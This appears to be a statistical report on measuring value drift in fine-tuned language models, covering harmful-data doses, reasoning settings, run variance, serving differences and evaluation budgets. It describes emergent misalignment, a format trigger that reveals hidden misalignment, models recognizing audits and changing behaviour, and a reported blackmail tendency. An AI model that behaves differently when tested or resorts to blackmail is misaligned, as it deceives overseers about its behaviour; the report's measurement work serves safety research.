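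Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than a better judge would, because most of the noise comes from the models' randomness. The advice is sound, but the reason holds only for single answers. When a model has drifted a lot, most of the uncertainty in the average arises because some questions reveal far more drift than others, so collecting more answers to the same questions would help little. The remaining variation combines differences between questions with differences between wordings, which Kaplan doesn't report separately.

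Kaplan calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole questions with all their wordings 10,000 times. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times the resulting standard error, because a two-sided 5% test requires 1.96 standard errors and 80% power adds 0.84. On the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on (about 95% aligned answers), 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off (about 85%), and 8 to 11 points for Llama (about 63%). On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable difference was 11 to 23 points.

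These limits apply to comparisons between particular sets of weights, because the resampling leaves out variance between training runs. For Qwen with reasoning on, the minimum detectable difference of 3.2 points implies a standard error of 1.14. If training runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for comparing training recipes would be $\sqrt{1.14^2 + 2 \times 2^2}$, or 3.05, and the minimum detectable difference would be 8.5 points.

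### The same weights with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen did not seem to drift until the dose of harmful training reached 90%, but the same weights drifted at much lower doses with reasoning off.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, self-interest drift | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen without reasoning, self-interest drift | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
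| Llama, self-interest drift | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen with reasoning, harmful answers to new medical questions | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen without reasoning, harmful answers to new medical questions | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At the 75% dose, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also found almost no drift at this dose with reasoning on. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice produced a drift of −41 points in Llama, compared with −31 for the medical advice. In Qwen with reasoning on, the financial advice produced a drift of −6 points, which was marginally significant.

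The 30-point drift at the 75% dose is less certain than it appears in the table, because Kaplan measured the same weights without reasoning in two later experiments and found drifts of −20.9 and −22.9 points. At 100%, all three experiments agreed fairly well, at −42.9, −39.8 and −38.5. The questions were the same each time, so they can't explain the gap at 75%. Sampling noise would typically separate two such measurements by about 4 points, so the largest gap, 9.5 points, is unusual but not impossible. The hidden drift is large in all three experiments, but 20 to 30 points is a fairer summary than 30.

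Part of the difference between the settings comes from a ceiling effect. Reasoning also raised the aligned rate of the 0% model from 87.8% to 96.6%, which left less room for differences to show. Log-odds allow a rough correction. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the log-odds of an aligned answer by about 1.7. The same reduction from 96.6% would give about 84%, a drop of 12 points instead of 30. Kaplan observed a drop of only 1.2 points with reasoning on, so the ceiling could explain more than half of the gap between the settings but not the near disappearance of the drift.

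A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In an experiment that cut reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, the drift at the 75% dose fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence left a drift of about 15 points, but the evidence that such filler hides any drift is weak. At the 75% dose, only 6 of 349 replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model was not usually reasoning its way to a selfish choice and then concealing it.

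Kaplan offers two explanations besides the ceiling. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation, but nobody has yet reported that experiment on these models.

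The handling of long reasoning also affected the measured drift. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that used up its 8,000 tokens before reaching an answer and asked the question again. The 0% model ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drift at the 75% dose was a detectable 4 points. The drift measured with reasoning on in the main experiments therefore excludes some of the model's longest reasoning, which may have contained more drift.

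Other studies confirm that the reasoning setting changes scores, but not always in the same direction. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on harmful requests, with one answer per prompt. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, and the increase was significant at the three smaller sizes. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the small and largest Qwen3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of policy-violating requests in standard mode and 99.06% with longer reasoning, a difference barely larger than the margins of error.

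The change in these studies is caused by the reasoning setting, which the model's operator controls. A developer who compares two recipes with reasoning on measures the difference only for that setting, and the setting can interact with the recipe. For Qwen at the 75% dose, the interaction is up to 29 points. Averaging the drifts with reasoning on and off would give about −16, which describes neither setting. Under the rule from Li and Ni described earlier, the reasoning setting is a fixed factor, so an evaluator should report results for each setting separately.

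A test can also miss drift that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with three to six training runs per mixture. With up to 90% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. At 90%, adding a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, raised the shares to 25% and 43%. More runs or more samples of the standard questions would not have found this, because none would have included the triggering format.

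### Whether the training runs agree

Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different training seed, and the results agreed within their intervals. But two runs leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the run variance. The estimated standard deviation is the gap between the two runs divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and its 95% chi-squared interval extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

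| Fine-tune, self-interest | First run | Second run | Estimated standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | −1.2 | −2.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 25 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | −12.1 | −12.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 6.8 |
| Llama, 100% | −30.6 | −25.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 to 120 |

An upper limit of 120 points is impossible for a percentage, which shows how little one pair of runs can establish. The estimates also contain sampling noise. In the null test, two samples from identical weights typically differed by 3 points, or about 2 after averaging two samples from each model. The two Qwen runs at 100% differ by only 0.3 points, less than sampling noise alone would usually produce, so their close agreement is partly luck.

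Pooling the two Qwen pairs gives a more useful estimate. If the run variance is the same at both doses, the standard deviation is 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.6. This is decent evidence that Qwen's runs don't differ by 10 points on self-interest when reasoning is on. The result may not hold in other settings, because Qwen's aligned rate is close to its ceiling in this one and Han's four recipes, described earlier, had very different run variances. Kaplan's table of results with reasoning off, where the drift is largest, gives only one run per dose.

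The reference model is a bigger gap in the design. In the notation of the statistical model, the measured drift at dose $d$ is

$$\text{drift}_d = (\mu_d - \mu_0) + (R_d - R_0) + \text{noise}$$

where $R_0$ is the run effect of the 0% fine-tune. Kaplan trained that model once per base model and subtracted the same score from every dose. If its run happened to be 3 points more aligned than the average for its recipe, every drift on the curve is 3 points too negative. Repeating the 100% fine-tune can't reveal this, because both repeats are compared with the same reference.

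For Qwen with reasoning on, indirect evidence suggests that the 0% reference is not very unusual. The 1%, 5% and 7.5% fine-tunes nearly repeat it, since they differ from it in only 60, 300 and 450 of the 6,000 training answers. Their drifts were −1.5, −0.6 and 0.0 points. But Kaplan used the same training seed for all four, so their run effects may be similar. A repeat with a new seed would be better evidence.

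With reasoning off, the smallest dose Kaplan tested was 25%, so there are no such near-repeats. The 0% model was 5 points more aligned than the original Qwen in this setting, which could come from training on correct advice, a lucky run, or noise. If all 5 points were luck, the 4.7-point drift at the 25% dose would vanish, but the drift at 75% would still be about 25 points in the main experiment. The uncertain reference therefore matters mainly at low doses.

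Sharing a training seed between a harmful fine-tune and its control doesn't remove training variance from the comparison. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained each of eight models once on each of 13 datasets and gave each matched control the same seed, arguing that training randomness then can't cause a difference between the two. The shared seed gives both runs the same random choices at the start, but their training answers differ, so their weights start to diverge at the first update and chance can then affect each run differently. Some of the run effect may cancel, but measuring how much requires training repeated pairs.

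The apparent threshold between 75% and 90% in the reasoning-on results is also uncertain. It rests on one run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, which all drifted by 9 to 14 points, and two runs at 75%, which didn't. A threshold somewhere in that range is likely, but its location could shift with a new set of runs. The difference between reasoning on and off is better supported as a claim about these weights, because it compares the same two models in both settings and so needs no assumption about other runs.

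### Internal readings

Kaplan also looked for drift inside the models, using a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For a trait such as power-seeking, the method writes five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, and combines each with 30 questions. It then records the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a middle layer computes, at the end of each prompt. The direction of the trait is the difference between the two average states, scaled to length 1:

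$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-}{\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-\|}$$

After fine-tuning, the method averages the hidden states for 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average has moved along $\mathbf{d}$.

At the 25% dose, the power-seeking reading on Qwen had moved 20% of the way from its value in the 0% model to its value in the 100% model. It had moved 49% of the way at the 50% dose, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. Kaplan points out that self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size at the 75% dose. In the two later experiments, however, the drift at 75% was 53% and 59% of the drift at 100%, so the match is less exact than it looks.

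The readings also vary between training runs. Two Qwen models trained at the 100% dose with different training seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking, 21% on corrigibility (acceptance of correction) and 22% on confidence, but by only 2% on harmlessness. Resampling the 115 prompts changed the readings by 1% to 3%. An interval that accounts only for the choice of prompts would therefore make most of these readings look several times more precise than they are. The estimate of training noise is based on three pairs of runs.

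Kaplan found that the readings also respond to harmless training. The correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by roughly double the amount that the harmful answers added, although it didn't make the model's answers less aligned. Nghiem and colleagues, who trained three runs per condition, found that two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. An internal reading can show that training has changed a model, but to attribute the change to harmful data, a developer needs repeated runs of both the harmful fine-tune and a matched harmless one.

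### Differences between servers

Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's score varied by up to about 3 points between rented server instances. This matters for the reasoning-on dose curve because most doses ran on different instances from the 0% reference. The 75% dose's drift of −1.2 points and the gap between the two runs at that dose are both well within that range. The reasoning-off and Llama comparisons used the same instance for both models.

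The evidence for a real server effect is thin. In the published comparison, a later instance scored 2.8 points lower than the first, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. After Kaplan set aside replies that took no position on the question, the difference shrank to −0.3. Sampling noise could explain much of the difference, so it is safer to treat 3 points as an allowance than as an estimate of server variance.

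Differences between servers can be larger when they run different software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran identical weights at temperature 0 on five programs for serving models. Scores on one mathematics test differed by up to 16.6 points between programs, and one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks differed by 8.9 points. The paper attributes the gaps to default settings, which a user can correct, and to rounding differences from speed optimizations. Kaplan used a single program throughout, which avoids the differences in default settings.

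Rounding alone often changes the text of an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that swapping one routine inside a single serving program altered the output on 39% to 55% of prompts. In a value test at temperature 0.7, every answer is a random draw, so a changed text is no more informative than a second sample. A null test that runs the same model on two servers would directly measure whether the share of aligned answers changes, which is what matters.

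Such a test has to keep the prompts identical too. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of the prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs, though the hardware was not the cause. They fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

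## Observations of deployed models

Kaplan chose the training data, repeated some of the fine-tunes and ran the models on rented servers. Most people who compare language models can do none of this. They get one released model per version, from a single training run, so they can't estimate run variance however many questions they ask. They also reach the model through an interface that the developer or a reseller operates, so they can't be sure that the system behind it stays the same while they test it.

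### The service behind a model's name

A commercial model's name refers to a service, which consists of the weights and whatever the provider puts around them, such as a system prompt and filters that block or redirect some requests. Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. An outsider who asked both about biology might find a large gap and wrongly attribute it to training, even though the weights are the same.

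Providers also change a service without changing its name. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a report on its tests of the model, on June 9. The first version, quoted at length in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), described interventions that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic had changed these safeguards by June 11, and its revised text, *Claude Fable 5*, describes them as triggering a fallback to an Opus model. An evaluator who asked Fable 5 about training pipelines before and after the change could have been comparing two models under one name.

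Some providers offer dated, or "pinned", model versions that should always refer to the same weights. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) nevertheless found selective drift under a pinned checkpoint, and treats the serving date as part of the measured system. The study collected 1.35 million answers about moral dilemmas from ten models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang varied the questions by swapping "approve" for "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. Combining these changes separates a model's judgment from its bias toward a particular word, an option's position, or affirming whatever the question proposes. An evaluator who repeats such a test later can see which of these has changed.

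Huang found that with no reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual check, which compares a question with its reversed form, gave only −0.08 and so did not detect the pull. Huang found it again in all 15 combinations of label set and reasoning effort. This is strong evidence about Luna, but all 15 results come from one released model, so they can't show whether training a second model with Luna's recipe would produce the same pull.

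### A judge that changed between May and June 2026

The most dramatic report of drift under a pinned name concerns GPT-4o as a judge. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) tested how a judge's preferences affect an AI agent that learns from its verdicts. The agent answers each task with one of 11 strategies, which are short instructions such as "Solve step by step". The judge compares the answer with one written under a fixed baseline instruction. A win raises the strategy's weight, and so the chance that the agent picks that strategy again, by about 8%, while a loss lowers the weight by about 4%.

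Liu ran 30 rounds of this on text tasks, 30 on visual tasks, and 30 on visual tasks starting from the weights learned on text. If $\mathbf{w}_V$ stands for the final weights after visual tasks alone and $\mathbf{w}_{T \to V}$ for the final weights after text and then visual tasks, the coupling coefficient is

$$\gamma_{T \to V} = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_{T \to V} - \mathbf{w}_V\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_V\|}$$

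It measures how far the preferences the agent learned on text carry over to visual tasks. Liu also measured coupling in the other direction. The table gives the averages for the judge with the pinned name gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

| Batch | Repetitions | Text to visual | Visual to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| June | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| June, equal steps for wins and losses | 8 | 0 | 0 |
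| June 27, another provider | 5 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| June 27, another provider, equal steps | 5 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The May and June batches used the same protocol and the same proxy, api2d, which passes requests on to the model. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The eight May values ranged from 0.74 up, and all eight June values were zero. A random split of the 16 results into two groups of eight would put all the higher ones in May about once in 13,000 tries. Liu calls a silent update of the model "the only plausible explanation".

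The last two rows of the table weaken that inference. On June 27, Liu ran the same pinned version through another provider and found strong coupling again. If OpenAI changed the weights behind the version name, either it changed them back within weeks or the change reached only one provider. Liu interprets the rerun as proof that the coupling is real and that the zeros came from version drift, but the result fits at least as well with a fault in the proxy or software during the June batch.

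The zeros also look more like a fault than a change in the judge's preferences. The agent picks its strategies at random, so its weights should change even if the judge has no preferences. They do in Liu's baseline, where the judge answers at random and the concentration of the weights is 0.72 (0 means that every strategy has the same weight). The coupling was zero in every repetition and in both directions, as one would expect if the weights had never changed, perhaps because the calls failed or the software couldn't read the replies. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, the concentration and the accuracy were both 0, and Liu excluded that result as a data artifact.

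Another judge, Alibaba's qwen-plus, showed a similar pattern. Its coupling was zero in 25 of 30 repetitions and averaged 0.187 overall, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1, nearly as high as GPT-4o in May. A judge whose preferences had weakened would more likely give many intermediate values.

None of this rules out a real change in the model. GPT-4o might, for example, have started to give verdicts in a form the software couldn't use. The judge's raw replies from June would probably settle the question. Liu could also have resent the stored May answers to the judge in June, holding everything but the judge constant. Liu cites a method by Li that uses fixed reference points in this way and correctly identified whether the system or the judge had drifted in all 240 tests. Without such a check, the audit supports the claim that the service Liu reached in June behaved differently.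 This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on a remote judge, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI updated the model.

### How developers compare a model with its predecessor

Developers can avoid most of these problems because they have access to the weights. Anthropic's broadest test of values is its automated behavioral audit, in which one model plays users and tools in simulated scenarios and a judge model scores the tested model's behavior. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores them on roughly 30 dimensions. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports roughly 2,000 scenarios for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026.

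Anthropic reports the results as comparisons between named models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5's audit scores as the best of any model to date. Three weeks earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reported a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared with Opus 5, but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic also treats some gaps as noise. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports election-integrity results slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error.

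Such margins can account for the choice of scenarios, the randomness of the answers and the inconsistency of the judge. They can't account for run variance because, unless a card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot of each model. A snapshot is a copy of the weights saved during training. Testing several snapshots of one run can't replace repeating the run, because any two snapshots share the same training up to the earlier one, and the later one has had more training. A developer can therefore report that its new model misbehaves less often in an audit, which is what users need to know, but can't attribute the improvement to the new training method from these results alone.

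Outside testers may examine different weights from those the developer releases. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, observed the research skills of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on November 9, and any training in the seven weeks between could have changed it.

The test can change as well. On September 22, OpenAI noted in its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, which lets readers compare Astra with later models on the same tests. Comparing later models with Astra's original scores in the main text would mix results from different tests. The same changelog corrects Astra's results on the medical test HealthBench, which OpenAI had run with a wrong configuration.

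The choice of prompts can favor the newer model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke bad behavior. If a developer selects such requests because the predecessor handled them badly, part of the improvement is regression to the mean. Some of the predecessor's bad responses would be due to sampling noise, so a second sample from it would also do better.

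Models may also differ in how often they recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated an audit scenario as a test and let that affect a substantive choice:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
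| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If each share comes from about 2,000 transcripts, the 7-point gap between the last two models is more than four standard errors, while the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 is well within sampling noise. An audit might therefore show better behavior in Mythos 5.2 partly because that model more often reacts to being tested. In the statistical model, this effect is an interaction between the recipe and the test, so adding scenarios of the same kind wouldn't remove it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

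### Choosing which snapshot to release

Another problem arises if test results influence which weights the developer releases. A critic of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 argued in 2025 that the company seemed to run the same evaluations on many snapshots, use the results to guide training, and stop when enough of them passed. Any model released this way passes the tests because passing was a condition of release. It may have passed by chance while other models from the same training process often fail similar tests, and it may fail them too on questions that were not used to select it.

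To calculate the bias in a simple case, suppose a developer makes five candidates with the same recipe. Their true rates of accepting shutdown vary around 88% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score is based on 200 answers. As in the report's first example, sampling noise raises the standard deviation of the scores to 3.8 points. The best of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 92.4%.

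On average, the winner's true rate is 90.8%. The other 1.6 points of its score are sampling luck and would disappear if the developer tested it again with fresh answers. The remaining lead of 2.8 points over the recipe's average is real, and users of the released model benefit from it, but a new run of the recipe would average 88%. Picking the winner also biases comparisons between models. If the developer picked the successor from ten candidates instead of five, its score would be about 1.4 points higher even if the recipe hadn't changed. Snapshots from a single run probably differ less than separately trained candidates. If so, sampling luck would make up a larger share of a winning snapshot's lead.

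A member of the assessment team replied that this wasn't a good description of the process. The team had relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, instead of a fixed list of questions. It hadn't tried hard to improve the assessment's results. One of the most prominent problems was a tendency to blackmail in certain scenarios, and the team had addressed it only with broad interventions that might make the model less harmful in general. He accepted the critic's description for more mundane behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. He also conceded that adaptive tests raise a similar concern, because a developer could keep training until its best searches no longer found anything. Another member added that the team hadn't strictly separated the tests that informed training from those in the final assessment, but had given less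 weight to tests it had already used heavily in training.

The reply makes strong selection unlikely for the adaptive parts of that assessment, but the concern remains for refusal rates, which are also among the easiest scores to compare across models. The same effect is possible in later releases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version went into internal use on February 24, six weeks before the card appeared, and some of the problematic actions in the card came from early versions. Developers could show how much selection matters by publishing the scores of the candidates they didn't release. If some of those candidates came from separate runs of the same recipe, the scores would also let outsiders directly estimate run variance in a leading model.

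## How many questions, wordings, samples and training runs are needed

Before collecting any answers, a developer with rough values for the variance components can calculate the smallest difference a comparison could detect. The same calculation shows whether to use the next part of the budget for more questions, wordings, samples or training runs.

### The smallest difference a design can find

The minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors, as in the drift test. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but a true gap of that size would give a significant result only half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger gives a significant result 80% of the time. Developers who worry more about missing an unsafe model than about raising a false alarm can use Kaplan's conversions,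 which multiply the minimum by 1.16 to detect the difference 90% of the time and by 1.29 to detect it 95% of the time.

Some published detectable differences leave out the extra 0.84 standard errors needed for an 80% chance of detection. Anand's figures for judge-scored benchmarks use only 1.96 standard errors, as do those of Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six training seeds and measured how unequally it transcribed different groups of speakers. They calculate that two single runs must differ by 2.77 times the standard deviation between runs ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$) to be significantly different. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, but the true difference has to be 11.9 points for an 80% chance of passing it.

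The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the developer knows the standard error. With only a few training runs, the developer has to estimate it from their scatter, which can be much too small by luck. Student's t distribution allows for this by raising the threshold. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares four variants of a small language model with three training runs each, uses 4.30 instead of 1.96 for the interval around each average. If run variance makes up nearly all of the error, the multipliers are:

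| Training runs per recipe | Minimum detectable difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 |

### Spending 2,000 answers

The invented comparison of two shutdown recipes had standard deviations of 3 points between runs, 10 for the recipe-by-question effect, 15 for the recipe-by-wording effect and 30 for sampling. With these values, the variance formula gives the standard error of any other design. Every design below uses 2,000 answers per recipe, except the one in the second row.

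| Runs | Questions | Wordings | Samples | Standard error | 2.8 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5.1 points | 14.3 points |
| 1 | 40 | 5 | unlimited | 5.0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 10 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

Going from one training run to five lowers the standard error far more than taking unlimited samples from one run would. The sampling term stays the same because the total number of answers does not change.

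Both five-run designs contain 200 different prompts, so their wording terms are equal. The improvement from 3.4 to 2.8 points comes entirely from asking 200 questions instead of 40. Adding a new question helps average out both the question effect and the wording effect, while rewording an existing question helps only with the wording effect. Using several wordings per question makes sense when good questions are scarce, or when the developer wants to know how much the wording matters. Extra questions don't average out the effect of a shared template, so a developer should use several templates even with 200 questions, and show the answer options in both orders.

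None of these designs could reliably detect the 4-point drop in the example. That would take about 16 training runs of each recipe and 800 questions, with every model answering each question twice, for a total of 25,600 answers per recipe.

### Questions and samples for a claim about the weights

A developer who only wants to know whether two particular models differ can ignore run variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions for this case, when both models answer the same questions:

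$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the models' true difference across questions, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' sampling variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. For the shutdown example with one wording per question, $\omega^2$ is $2 \times 0.10^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2$, or 0.065, and each sampling variance is 0.09. Detecting a 4-point difference takes about 1,200 questions answered once, 760 answered twice or 410 answered ten times. Asking once uses the fewest answers, 1,200 per model compared with 4,100 when asking ten times. Ten answers per question are the better choice only if writing a question costs much more than collecting an answer.

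Extra samples per question help little once $\omega^2$ dominates. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and fairly random model answers, going from one sample to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited samples would only cut it to 6.6.

If the model answers in a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, the developer can read the probability of the answer instead of sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature 0 removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions.

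### Training runs for a claim about the recipe

When run variance dominates, each recipe needs about

$$J \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_R}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \frac{15.7\,\sigma_R^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs to detect a difference of $\Delta$. With $\sigma_R = 3$ points, that is 16 runs for a 3-point difference and 6 for a 5-point difference. Allowing for the estimated standard error adds about one run in each case. The number grows with the square of the precision. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. It calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 runs of each recipe, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. The Greek reasoning study used the same formula with 90% power and reached 11 to 40 runs.

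Only the spread between independent runs belongs in this formula. Ginjala and colleagues measured the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. When they increased one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the usual interval for a single model became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between runs hardly changed, going from 1.27 to 1.22. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio would take 94 runs per configuration, which they describe as more than anyone will train.

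A developer should divide the training runs about equally between the two recipes. Suppose the developer has one old model and trains the successor's recipe ten times. With $\sigma_R = 3$ points, the part of the standard error due to training runs is $3\sqrt{1 + 1/10}$, or 3.1 points, because extra runs of the successor's recipe don't reduce the variance from the old recipe's single run. Splitting the same eleven runs five and six would lower it to 1.8 points.

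Runs can also differ at two stages of training. Chang and colleagues measured how often 150 models with 1 billion parameters failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. They had three pretraining runs for each of 25 sets of pretraining data, and two post-training runs for each pretrained model. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs, 2.1 between post-training runs and 0.15 from sampling, with about 64,000 answers per model. For $n_B$ pretraining runs with $n_P$ post-training runs each, the standard error of one recipe's average is

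$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{n_B} + \frac{2.1^2}{n_B n_P}}$$

| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs of each | Total models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |

Two models from different pretraining runs give a better estimate than four from the same run, though the intervals around 2.9 and 2.4 overlap. With fewer than eight pretraining runs, no number of post-training runs would bring the error down to 1 point. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on six-model averages 23% of the time.

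### Dividing a budget between runs and answers

Suppose a training run costs $c_R$, an answer costs $c_A$ including the judge, and the developer collects $n$ answers from each of $J$ runs. A recipe then costs $J(c_R + c_A n)$, and the variance of its average is $(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_w^2/n)/J$, where $\sigma_w$ is the spread of answers within a run. Multiplying the two removes $J$:

$$\text{cost} \times \text{variance} = \sigma_R^2 c_R + \sigma_w^2 c_A + \sigma_R^2 c_A n + \frac{\sigma_w^2 c_R}{n}$$

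The third term grows with $n$ and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_R\,\sigma_w^2}{c_A\,\sigma_R^2}}$$

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula. A larger budget should buy more runs, each with the same number of answers.

For example, suppose a fine-tuning run costs 50 dollars and an answer costs half a cent. With $\sigma_w = 0.30$ and $\sigma_R = 0.03$, the best number of answers per run is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 10 = 1{,}000$. The table shows what 550 dollars per recipe can buy, ignoring the question and wording terms.

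| Answers per run | Runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 12,000 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.2 |

The number of answers doesn't have to be exact. Collecting ten times too many or too few raises the standard error by about a third, but putting the whole budget into answers from a single model triples it. Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which a patient costs 60 and a measurement 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. A study with four would cost 8,400, compared with 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one.

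The 1,000 answers should cover as many questions as possible. If the developer has only 200 questions in one wording and asks each five times, the question and wording terms raise the standard error from 1.4 to 2.3 points. With 1,000 questions asked once each, the standard error is 1.6 points.

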